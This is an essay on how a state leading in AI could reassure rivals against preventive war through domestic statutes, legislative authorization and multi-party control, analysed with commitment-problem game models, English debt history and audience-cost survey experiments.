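# Domestic law and shared control as ways for a leading AI state to reassure its rivals

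## Why a state ahead in AI might want to reassure its rivals

A state leads in artificial intelligence when its government or companies have the most capable AI systems by a margin that rivals consider strategically important. Such a lead can make the state less safe, because rivals who fear how it might use far stronger systems may rush their own development and neglect safety, or may attack while an attack could still work. The leader can try to lower that risk by hardening its data centres or threatening retaliation. It can also try to convince rivals that it will not use its lead to conquer or cripple them. Words alone are unlikely to convince them, but the leader might be able to limit itself through domestic laws and procedures that its own government would have to break or repeal before using its AI systems against another country.

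### The race in late 2026

The United States leads in AI today, and China is second. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier against a changing group of dozens of Chinese laboratories. The size of China's lag is less clear because estimates measure different things. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a Mozilla estimate of four months for the Chinese models that anyone can download and run. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls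 and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

Rankings also become outdated within weeks. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Chris McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that it is probably the most capable Chinese model. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), it ranked third in the world in July on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it ranked ninth, behind newer American models.

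The gap looks much wider in hacking, which has obvious military uses. American and British government testers examined K3 in July and published the results as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent overall on cyberattack tasks, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). For a government deciding how worried to be, this difference probably matters more than the 3 percent gap on general benchmarks.

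### Could a lead become decisive?

A lead of a few months in AI worries rivals because it might compound, as AI systems help to build their successors, until one state holds a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on other states and keep doing so. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known account of how this might happen. It treats superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a way to speed up all later military invention, and it distinguishes two levels of danger. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, suddenly wreck an opponent's critical infrastructure by cyberattack, though the opponent's nuclear weapons would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could escape nuclear retaliation altogether, perhaps because its sensors could locate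 every submarine, or because its missile defences could stop any missiles that survived its first strike.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the second level is reachable. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon argues that an AI-equipped attacker would need either a first strike that destroys all of an opponent's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them. For a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stocks at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and no realistic test of the whole operation is possible, so even a very intelligent system could not reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender also has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and command networks cut off from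 the outside. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could turn to other means of delivery, such as smuggling small bombs into the attacker's cities and hiding them there. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion even though its economy is tiny next to that of the United States. A further burst of American economic growth would not change that.

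This argument is strong for states with well-protected nuclear weapons, but it doesn't apply to the many states that have none. It also assumes that the defender has time to adapt, so it is weaker if AI capabilities arrive suddenly. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces, and that the speed of the defender's response would depend on politics and organization. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also holds that it is far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible. Informed people's personal estimates of the odds differ widely. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney puts the chance that the only state with superintelligence would gain such an advantage above one half, while a reader who had studied the question replied with a figure under 10 percent.

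### What rivals believe

The risk of war depends less on the technical facts than on what leaders believe. As Karl Mueller of the research organization RAND argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, a government may attack to stop a breakthrough that was never going to happen.

American rhetoric gives rivals some reason to believe the worst about American intentions. In July 2026, President Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes the remark with concern. Two months later Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named two American systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that Chen did not accuse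 anyone of using either model against China, but wrote that some countries could now find and exploit weaknesses at a scale that put Chinese infrastructure at serious risk.

Chen listed both systems as matters of national security even though they belong to private companies. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers also treated the company's achievement as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. This view has some basis, because the US government buys AI for military use from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, under contracts worth up to $200 million, and could work more closely with them in a crisis. Even if the ties stayed loose, a foreign government could not easily tell. A domestic limit that bound only the armed forces would therefore leave out much of what rivals are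 watching.

Still, a state can be alarmed about hacking without fearing conquest. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) lists AI agents that act without oversight among Beijing's likely main worries, and that danger could also come from China's own systems. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, finds little sign that Chinese experts expect a sudden strategic defeat. He writes that most reports describe them as seeing a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

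### Preventive war and the promise nobody can enforce

A preventive war is an attack that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. It differs from pre-emption, where a state strikes because it thinks the enemy is about to. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples of preventive attacks considered in the nuclear age: the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed striking the Soviet Union to thwart its rise, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A state could attack a rival's AI programme by firing missiles at data centres, or through cyberattacks, sabotage or the assassination of researchers.

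Delaney uses an argument from a 1995 article by Fearon to explain why the two sides would not simply make a deal. War destroys things, so two states that agree on the likely outcome should both prefer to settle. If one has an 80 percent chance of winning, the other can hand over 80 percent of what is at stake, and both avoid the damage of a war. One obstacle is secrecy. Satellite images can show how many data centres a state has but not what software runs inside them, so the two sides may disagree about who is stronger. The other obstacle is the commitment problem, which would remain even if each side could see everything.

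Suppose the leader offers today to respect its rival's borders and government for good. The rival would happily accept those terms, but if the leader holds a decisive advantage in five years, no state or coalition can punish it for changing its mind. The rival can foresee this. It also can't tell from the offer whether the leader is honest, since an honest leader and a dishonest one would both make it to get through the dangerous years without a war. The leader lacks a credible commitment, a promise that others expect it to keep even when it would gain by breaking it. Delaney points out that the rival may not object to another country's superintelligence as such. It might welcome a share of the resulting wealth if it could be sure of surviving to receive it.

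A promise of this sort is an assurance, which takes the form "if you do not do this, I won't harm you", whereas a threat takes the form "if you do this, I will harm you". Deterrence needs both, because a state that expects harm whatever it does has no reason to hold back. As a state grows stronger, its threats become easier to believe because it can carry them out more easily, and its assurances become harder to believe for the same reason. Much of the classic research on credibility concerns threats, where the embarrassing failure is backing down. With assurances, the worry is "backing in", which means using force after promising to stay out. Voters may not punish backing in as they punish backing down, and whether they do matters for any reassurance that relies on audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment.

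### Restraint, sabotage or resilience

Patell and Guest, who work at the research institutes GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made the fullest case for reassurance in February 2026. They define "restraint" as a US decision not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it had AI that would let it do so easily, and they call making such a threat "trampling". They present restraint as serving the United States' own interests, not as a favour to China or Russia. A preventive war with a major power would be ruinous for the United States even if it won. During the Cold War, Washington sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war.

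Patell and Guest acknowledge two problems. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that how the United States behaves while others can still hurt it may be weak evidence of how it would behave once they cannot. Penalties that look heavy today may also look trivial to a country that AI has made enormously richer. The second, the type shift problem, is that a rival could judge the current government's intentions correctly and still be wrong about a later one, because presidents change and people change when they acquire power. They concede that their near-term proposals would probably not completely reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it.

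Real rivals are unlikely to be so certain. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one against them. They may also expect to catch up in time, in which case a promise needs to hold for only some years. Several measures that are weak individually might together give such a rival enough confidence, short of proof, to judge that waiting is safer than attacking. The strategy is therefore most useful when rivals fear what the leading state will do but are not certain of it.

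Hendrycks takes the opposite view. In a later piece that Patell and Guest quote, he and Adam Khoja write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If that is right, stability has to come from force. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each power stands ready to sabotage any rival project that seeks a strategic monopoly, and because every power knows this, none of them tries to gain one. Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility of building trust deliberately.

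Mazarr objects to the sabotage scheme itself, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that with no clear threshold for when to strike, each side would be close to paranoid about the other. Mazarr proposes instead that both powers formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, show restraint in using new capabilities, continue their own research and make their societies harder to disrupt. This restraint differs from Patell and Guest's, because a state that promised to leave a rival's laboratories alone could still trample the rival later. Mazarr can ask for less because Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, with no single moment at which one side could seize control. Mazarr, too, accepts that promises alone would not be enough while the two governments trust each other so little.

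Several RAND researchers, including Zachary Burdette and Mueller, go further and argue in a 2025 article that AI probably will not cause the next big war. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end of the range of opinion and Hendrycks at the high end. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller explains that AI would have to give a government a motive to attack, and that government would then have to decide that attacking was worth the risk. China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering and then copy the results, in which case bombing them would be self-defeating. If the RAND researchers are right, the leading state has less fear to calm, and modest measures are easier to justify than drastic ones.

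### Three domestic devices

Most of what Patell and Guest discuss lies outside domestic law, from diplomacy to storing AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize them if the United States broke its word. The domestic part of the strategy consists of three devices.

A statutory ban is a law that forbids a use of AI or denies money for it. Congress could bar every agency from spending money on AI-run attacks against another country's nuclear command network unless that country had attacked first. An authorization requirement allows the use, but the executive must first get the legislature's consent. A president would then need a vote of Congress before ordering a first strike with an AI-designed weapon, even if the strike put no soldiers at risk. Under multi-party control, several separate people or institutions must agree before a system can operate in a given way. A version of a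 frontier model without its safeguards might run only after the defence department, a judge and the company that built it had each entered their own code.

Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent for the last of these. Patell and Guest take permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from firing a warhead without authorization, as evidence that a state can credibly lock a weapon. They add that the locks constrain individuals and not the military as a whole. That would reassure a foreign government worried about a rogue officer, but a government worried about a deliberate decision in Washington would want to know who holds the codes, whether those people answer to the president, and what happens to the arrangement once the president declares an emergency.

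## How a domestic limit could change a rival's calculation

A rival deciding whether to attack compares the damage of a war now with the harm it may suffer later if it waits and the leading state dominates it. A law in the leading state helps only if it lowers the rival's estimate of that later harm. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that concessions made today may not be enough to prevent war when the balance of power is shifting quickly and by a large amount.

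Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states are dividing territory that yields an income of 1 this year and 1 next year. The declining state would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of the income. By fighting now, it can therefore expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year, or 1.12 over both years. By next year its chance of winning will have dropped to 5 percent, so the rising state will then concede no more than 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Even if the rising state hands over all of this year's income, the declining state gets only 1.04 from peace, which is less than it expects from war. The rising state could promise more next year, but nothing would force it to keep that promise, which is the commitment problem. A domestic limit tries to supply the missing enforcement from inside the rising state.

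### The game, move by move

Patell and Guest built a small game to find out when a promise of restraint would hold. They took its structure from Powell and from Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), but the state in their game wants to show that it will not use a decisive advantage once it has one, whereas Fearon's wants to show that it will fight.

At the start, chance makes the leader either restrained or aggressive. The leader knows its own type, but the rival knows only the odds. The leader then chooses m, the penalty it will suffer if it later breaks its promise. The rival sees m and either attacks or waits. An attack starts a war that ends the game, and each side loses c. If the rival waits, the leader gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. If it does, the rival loses V_B, which is larger than c. Exploitation is worth V_D to an aggressive leader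 and nothing to a restrained one.

| Outcome | Rival | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | −c | −c | −c |
| The rival waits and the leader exploits its lead | −V_B | −m | V_D − m |
| The rival waits and the leader holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game is easiest to solve from the last move. A restrained leader never exploits its advantage, because it would incur the penalty m and gain nothing. An aggressive leader gets V_D − m by exploiting and 0 by holding back, so it holds back only if V_D ≤ m. The penalty must therefore be at least as large as the gain that a very aggressive government would see in domination. If V_D is 50, a penalty of 60 deters an aggressive leader, but a penalty of 30 leaves it 20 better off for breaking its word.

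The rival can work this out too, so it waits if the penalty is large enough. If the leader accepts no penalty, the rival in Patell and Guest's solution expects exploitation and attacks. Both kinds of leader therefore accept the penalty at the first move. A restrained leader loses nothing by accepting the penalty, since it never expects to incur it. An aggressive leader would prefer to dominate, but it also accepts because holding back gives it a payoff of 0, while war gives it −c.

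Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, because both types behave alike and the rival learns nothing about the leader's character. If the penalty is large enough, the rival doesn't need to learn anything, because even an aggressive leader will keep its word. If the penalty is small, an aggressive leader will still sign but break its word later, so the rival has only its earlier opinion of the leader to rely on. If c is 20 and V_B is 100, the rival will wait only if it puts the chance of an aggressive leader at 20 percent or less.

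A restrained leader and an aggressive one would act differently in one case. Suppose the aggressive leader also fears that if it leaves its advantage unused, the rival might build powerful AI of its own, and it puts the harm of that prospect at r. If r is at least c, and the penalty is at least V_D + c, the aggressive leader would rather fight at once than accept the limit. With the numbers above, the penalty would have to be 70 or more. Signing would then prove that a leader was restrained, because an aggressive one would reveal itself by refusing and start the war. Powell describes a similar case from 1939. After Germany occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew surer that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy, and this better information made war more likely. A proposed limit that fails in the legislature, or one that a later government repeals, could alarm a rival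 in the same way.

### Why spending money up front does not help

Fearon distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs that they incur only if they fail to follow through, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilizing troops. Lisa Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits this distinction with separating commitment from signalling, which earlier scholars had often confused. Tying hands changes what a government will want to do later, while sinking costs can only reveal what it already wants. In Fearon's game-theoretic models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Sunk costs can make a threat believable because a government that cares more about an issue will spend more to show it.

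Upfront payments don't make a promise of restraint credible. In Patell and Guest's second version of the game, the leader pays m at the beginning whatever it does later. At the last move, an aggressive leader gets V_D − m by exploiting its advantage and −m by holding back, so it always exploits. The payment also doesn't reveal which type of leader is making it, because an aggressive leader gains more from avoiding an attack. If V_D is 50 and c is 20, an aggressive leader would pay up to 70 to avoid an attack, while a restrained one would pay only up to 20. Any payment large enough to deter an aggressive leader from posing as restrained would therefore deter a restrained leader too.

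Costs that the leader must pay later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a military base, fail for the same reason. Quek calls these installment costs in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, and also describes reducible costs, which a state pays in advance and can partly recover through its later actions. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost could improve credibility when they were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. Reducible costs also do well in Patell and Guest's game, provided the leader recovers its stake by holding back. They work under the same condition as a penalty, V_D ≤ m, but do not depend on anyone being willing to punish the leader afterwards. Storing AI chips abroad would create a reducible cost.

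Few real measures fit only one category. Branislav Slantchev argues that military actions both sink costs and tie hands, and the same is true of legislation. The favours a president trades to get a ban through Congress are a sunk cost, and the salaries of the inspectors who police it are an installment cost. A rival should give both little weight and ask instead what the government would lose, or be unable to do, if it later wanted to break the law. Patell and Guest allow that the early expense may help indirectly, since voters might be angrier with a leader who breaks a promise after wasting their money on it.

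### How much doubt a rival can tolerate

The leader's type has stayed fixed so far, but governments change. Patell and Guest therefore let a restrained leader turn aggressive, with probability p, between the promise and the moment of advantage. A rival that waits then expects to lose p × V_B, and a rival that attacks loses c. It waits if

p ≤ c/V_B.

If c is 20 and V_B is 100, the rival can tolerate a risk of up to 20 percent. All the figures in this example are illustrative, and only the ratio between c and V_B matters. If the rival could instead cripple the leader's data centres by covert sabotage, and this lowered c to 5, it would wait only if the risk was 5 percent or less. Other things being equal, a domestic limit is therefore more likely to prevent a war than to prevent sabotage.

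The formula assumes the rival is sure that the present leader is restrained. A rival that sees a 10 percent chance that the leader is already aggressive, and a 10 percent chance that a restrained one will turn aggressive, faces a total risk of 19 percent. The formula also assumes that every leader who turns aggressive will exploit the advantage. Under a penalty this is too pessimistic, because a change of leader matters only if the new one values domination at more than the penalty, m. A penalty of 60 restrains an aggressive leader whose V_D is 50, whether the aggression is new or was there from the start. With that penalty, p should therefore stand for the risk that someone who values domination at more than 60 comes to power, or that the penalty loses some of its force. The second possibility is Patell and Guest's power shift problem.

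Real rivals also have doubts that the rival in the game lacks. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60 percent chance that the leader will get it. The rival then puts the leader's overall chance of getting the advantage at 30 percent. Even if the leader gets it, the rival is harmed only if the domestic limit fails and the leader uses its opportunity. If the chance of that is f, the rival's expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × f × 100, which is at most 20 if f is no more than 67 percent. So this rival would be willing to wait even if the limit was more likely to fail than to hold. If it put the leader's overall chance of getting the advantage at 20 percent, it would wait even with no domestic limit in place.

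This is the best argument for modest domestic measures, but it weakens as the technology advances. Once the rival is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, the failure rate it can accept drops from 67 percent back to 20 percent. A law that reassured the rival when the outcome was uncertain may therefore no longer do so a year before the leader's breakthrough.

Small yearly risks also add up. A limit with a 2 percent chance of failing each year has an 18 percent chance of failing within ten years. At 5 percent a year, the ten-year risk is 40 percent. A rival that was certain the leader would gain an advantage could accept the safer limit for about eleven years and the riskier one for four. A rival that put the odds of that advantage at 30 percent could accept even the riskier limit for about two decades. But the yearly risk is unlikely to stay constant. A law against AI attacks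 on other countries is easy to obey while nobody can carry one out, so a clean record in the early years is weak evidence that the law will hold once such an attack could succeed.

Patell and Guest assume that a preventive attack always stops the leader. If it worked only half the time, the rival in the basic example could tolerate a 40 percent risk rather than 20, because attacking would leave much of the danger in place. But waiting can also be expensive. Powell points out that states sometimes fight because the forces needed to deter an enemy forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. If the rival had to spend 5 on extra defences while it waited, the tolerable risk would fall from 20 percent to 15.

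### A penalty after the act or a barrier before it

Law can enter this calculation in two ways. One is through a penalty for an executive who breaks the law, perhaps impeachment, prosecution or defeat at the next election. The game represents this penalty as m. Experiments can test whether voters punish broken promises of restraint, but the game already shows how large the punishment would have to be. It must outweigh V_D, and few domestic punishments would outweigh the value an aggressive politician might place on world domination. Patell and Guest think audience costs would probably not be enough on their own.

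A barrier prevents the executive from acting until someone else agrees. It can therefore stop an aggressive president without outweighing the value that president places on domination (V_D), but only if it leaves part of the decision with people who don't share the president's aims.

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the general theory of such arrangements. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. He argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move further apart. A veto player who wants the same thing as another adds no protection. A president and a legislature controlled by a party loyal to the president may therefore act as a single veto player, even if the constitution gives each a veto. Similarly, additional key holders reduce the risk only as far as they decide independently.

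When veto players fail to agree, the result may not be the promised outcome. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, calls the result of such a disagreement the reversion point. A government that has promised to repay its debts and then loses revenue must raise taxes or cut spending. If one veto player blocks both, the government defaults, so an extra veto can make the promise less reliable. Deadlock helps preserve a promise not to attack, because the government keeps that promise by doing nothing. This advantage disappears if the law lapses unless the legislature renews it, or if the executive can act without prior approval and opponents need a majority to stop it.

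A barrier also works only to the extent that it is hard to bypass. If the president can order technicians to run a system without the required consent, and they obey, the rule works only as a penalty, and m is whatever the president suffers for the override. A rule can also be both a penalty and a barrier. Patell and Guest discuss a duty to consult Congress mainly as a way to make an attack more politically damaging, since it gives lawmakers a formal occasion to object. A duty to obtain Congress's consent would add a barrier, as long as the people who operate the weapons insisted on seeing that consent.

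### Why a government would obey its own law

Either route is useless if the executive can ignore the law when it matters. In the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign who can repeal a law can escape it at will, and that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". Levinson quotes the line in *Parchment and Politics* (2011), an article on why powerful people ever respect constitutional limits. Lawyers usually answer that the courts will enforce these limits. Levinson objects that this answer still doesn't explain why people with armies listen to judges.

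The classic example of a government that bound itself concerns debt. Under the early Stuart kings, the English Crown forced its subjects to lend it money and repaid them when it chose. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent, and the lenders did not get their principal back until 1628. In 1672 the Crown halted payment on more than a million pounds of debt. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, explain that a king who hopes to borrow again has reason to repay, but wars kept threatening the Crown's survival, and a king who may soon lose the throne has little interest in future loans. Concern for reputation could fail to restrain a leading AI state for a related reason, since a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation has little reason to protect its reputation.

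In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and placed new limits on the Crown. The Crown now needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its loans, and it could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent at the end of the decade, and to 3 percent by the 1730s. North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to trust the government, because they were lending far more at lower interest rates.

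They give two reasons why the Crown kept to the bargain. Its opponents had already dethroned Charles I and James II, so the threat to remove another king was believable. Parliament also voted enough taxes that William could afford a major war against France without cheating. Discussions of AI have paid too little attention to this second reason. A president who can defend the country well without the forbidden system has much less reason to want it, so money for defence may add as much to a limit's credibility as stiffer punishments would.

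Stasavage accepts that English credit improved but disputes the cause. Most members of Parliament were landowners, and taxes on land helped service the debt, so Parliament had a motive to default too. Stasavage argues that the Whig party protected the creditors. Its landowners voted for repayment, and in return the financiers supported them on religion, foreign policy and the succession to the throne. Financiers made up only 10 to 15 percent of the House of Commons, but more than 85 percent of members never voted across party lines.

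In 1710 the rival Tory party took over the ministry and then won a landslide in the Commons. Bank of England shares fell by 20 percent between July and early November, and the government had to pay more to borrow, even though the constitution had not changed and England had already been at war for eight years. Stasavage estimates that, between 1690 and 1730, complete Whig control of Parliament made long-term government loans about two percentage points cheaper than complete Tory control did, although the number of loans in the data is small. *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage 2007) presents further statistical evidence and concludes that the improvement in public finance became secure only in 1715, when a long period of Whig dominance began.

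For a foreign rival, 1710 is a real example of a type shift. The institutions stayed in place, but different people took charge of them, and lenders revised their opinion within months. The preceding years are more encouraging. From 1701 to 1708 the Whigs lacked a majority in the Commons but held the House of Lords, and interest rates stayed low. Stasavage attributes this to the Bank of England, which handled a growing share of the government's money and could cut off the flow if the government defaulted. The government could take that power away only if every veto player agreed, so creditors were safe as long as their allies controlled one of them. Shared control of an AI system could work similarly if a separate body held something the executive could not do without and one reliable veto player stood ready to defend that body's powers.

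Historians and economists still disagree about the English case. *Political and Institutional Development in England* (Koyama 2026) studies 750 members of the Restoration Parliament and argues that the settlement achieved a solid coalition among the elites more than secure property rights. *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development* (Murrell 2009) even refers to the "insignificance" of the English Bill of Rights. These objections make it risky to credit the written rules alone, but they do not show that the rules were useless. Even on Stasavage's account, extra veto points made it more likely that the creditors' allies would hold at least one.

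Levinson concludes more generally that a commitment lasts if the people it empowers want the promised outcome and opponents cannot easily strip them of their power. Giving a veto to people who do not want that outcome can weaken the promise. In 1715, for example, French reformers proposed limited government in order to repudiate the royal debt. The second condition was not met in the United States when the Federalist party, having lost power after the election of 1800, tried to entrench itself in the judiciary. Thomas Jefferson's party repealed the law that had made this possible, began to impeach Federalist judges and intimidated the Supreme Court.

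A promise to a foreign state is especially likely to lack people at home who want to enforce it. English creditors had allies in Parliament, but no party in Washington exists to protect the Chinese government. A limit on American AI would therefore need support from Americans who have their own reasons to defend it. Members of Congress might defend it to preserve their say over war, and companies might defend it to keep their foreign customers. Some citizens might fear that a president who could crush a foreign power could also crush opponents at home. The party in office may also want to bind its successors. In 1946 Democrats in Congress expected to lose the presidency, and on one account that Levinson cites, they passed the Administrative Procedure Act to make it harder for their successors to undo the New Deal. A restrained government that expects an aggressive successor has a similar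 reason to leave a limit on AI in place, whether or not it wants to please a rival.

Such a law would still have to survive attempts to repeal it. Levinson describes several ways political arrangements become hard to remove. Groups that disagree about policy may keep a common procedure because fighting over it would leave them worse off. Parties that expect to take turns in office may each accept a restraint that will later bind the other. Officials and lobbyists put effort into learning how an institution works and then resist its abolition. Some policies also give people a reason to defend them, as the American tax break on mortgage interest did for homeowners. Most of these supports grow stronger with age. A new AI statute would have few of them, and might never acquire them if a decisive advantage were only a few years away. Legislators would therefore probably do better to extend an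 established procedure that people already depend on than to invent a new one.

In a reply to Levinson, Josh Chafetz argues that people accept constitutional limits partly out of interest, but may also feel morally bound to respect the community's decisions. This is plausible, but a foreign government would find such a feeling hard to observe and could not count on the next president sharing it. James Madison, a chief designer of the American system, did not expect written rules to hold in a serious emergency. He wrote in 1788 that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government into suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, "no written prohibitions on earth would prevent the measure".

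## Whether voters punish leaders who break a promise of restraint

A legal penalty can threaten a president only if someone is prepared to impose it. Impeachment and prosecution depend on other politicians, who pay attention to public opinion, so the size of the penalty depends largely on voters. Political scientists have studied how the public judges leaders who break their word for three decades, but most have studied threats. Only a few experiments test promises to stay out of a conflict, and their results are inconsistent.

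### From threats to promises

The argument about threats comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models a crisis as a contest of endurance. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and a leader who backs down suffers audience costs that grow as the public confrontation goes on. Suppose that giving up a disputed island would leave a leader 3 worse off, and fighting for it 5 worse off. The leader would give it up. But if the leader has publicly threatened war, and voters would punish a retreat by a further 4, giving up the island would leave the leader 7 worse off, so the leader would fight. An opponent who understands this will take the threat seriously. The threat also suggests that the leader values the island, because a leader who cared little about it would hesitate to risk the extra 4.

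Voters' punishment of empty threats is hard to observe in real crises, since leaders who expect it to be heavy will avoid making such threats. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by running experiments inside opinion surveys. Some Americans read that a country had invaded its neighbour, and that the president had threatened to intervene but then did nothing. Others read that the president had stayed out from the start. The invasion went ahead in both versions, so a difference in approval should reflect the empty threat. Disapproval was about 16 points higher among people who had read about the threat, and 72 percent of respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another. The extra disapproval increased with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active citizens.

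Even so, a threat is believable only if backing down would hurt the leader more than going to war would. Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the two. Similarly, a promise of restraint is believable only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain an aggressive leader sees in domination (V_D ≤ m).

Assurance also depends on voters punishing a leader for backing in, which means using force after promising not to. A public that admires toughness might punish only backing down. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) distinguishes people who disapprove of a leader's retreat from a threat because it is inconsistent from those who disapprove because making the threat was belligerent. Similarly, a voter who hates war will object to an attack whether or not the president had promised to avoid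 one, so the promise adds to the president's penalty only through voters who care that it was broken.

### The experiment on backing in

The main evidence comes from *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), which adapted Tomz's design. The study recruited 2,226 Americans between June and August 2014 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read that a foreign country had invaded its neighbour. In some versions the president said the United States would stay out, and in others the president threatened to send forces to help push back the invader. The invasion continued, and the president either sent the military or did not. Respondents then said whether they approved of how the president had handled the situation.

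| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and stayed out | 51% |
| Threatened force, then did nothing (backing out) | 29% |
| Backed out, citing new information | 65% |
| Threatened force and used it | 53% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force (backing in) | 41% |
| Backed in, citing new information | 51% |

Levy and colleagues compare presidents who ended up taking the same action. Presidents who threatened force and then stayed out did 22 points worse than those who stayed out all along (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 30). Presidents who promised to stay out and then used force did 12 points worse than those who threatened force and used it (interval 4 to 19). Voters punished a broken promise of restraint, but only about half as much as an empty threat.

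Levy and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. People were 8 points more likely to assume that a president who backed in had learned something new. They may also have taken the promise to stay out as applying only "at this time", so a later intervention did not seem a clear breach. A statute could deal with the second problem by defining the forbidden act and the length of the ban, which would make a breach harder to dispute.

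The follow-up questions are less encouraging for anyone hoping to reassure a rival. After the president backed in, the share of respondents who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American promises rose by more than 30 points, about as much as after backing out. Yet the share calling the president incompetent rose by only 8 points, compared with more than 30 for backing out, and respondents showed little concern about the country's general reputation. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) reports an experiment in which people cared more about a leader's competence than about how well the leader protected the nation's reputation. Voters might therefore not punish a president who broke a promise of restraint by using an AI lead to defeat a rival quickly, since the president might look very competent.

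The baseline is also a problem, because the 12 points measure the gap between a president who broke a promise and one who kept a threat. Some of that gap could be credit the second president got for giving the invader fair warning. To isolate the penalty for breaking a promise, the study would need to compare the president who broke it with one who used force after saying nothing. Levy and colleagues had no such group, although they mention silence as something to test later. Some respondents may also have disliked the threat itself, which would narrow the gap, so the true penalty for the broken promise might be larger or smaller than 12 points.

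### What an emergency does to the penalty

The last row of the table matters most for a law with an emergency exception. Levy and colleagues told some respondents that the president had received new information suggesting that involvement was in American interests, and that military experts agreed. Approval of backing in then rose to 51 percent, only 2 points below approval of the president who had threatened force and used it. The confidence interval for that difference runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 6, so the remaining penalty was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In a follow-up survey, they tested the new information and the experts' agreement separately and found that each generally reduced the penalty for inconsistency, the information slightly more.

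The president of a leading AI state would usually have a reason to offer for breaking a promise of restraint. Intelligence agencies might report that the rival was close to a breakthrough or was preparing to sabotage American data centres. The evidence would be secret, so voters could not check it, and the president would decide how much of it to release. A rival should therefore consider the penalty voters would still impose after hearing the president's best excuse, since an aggressive president would be sure to offer one.

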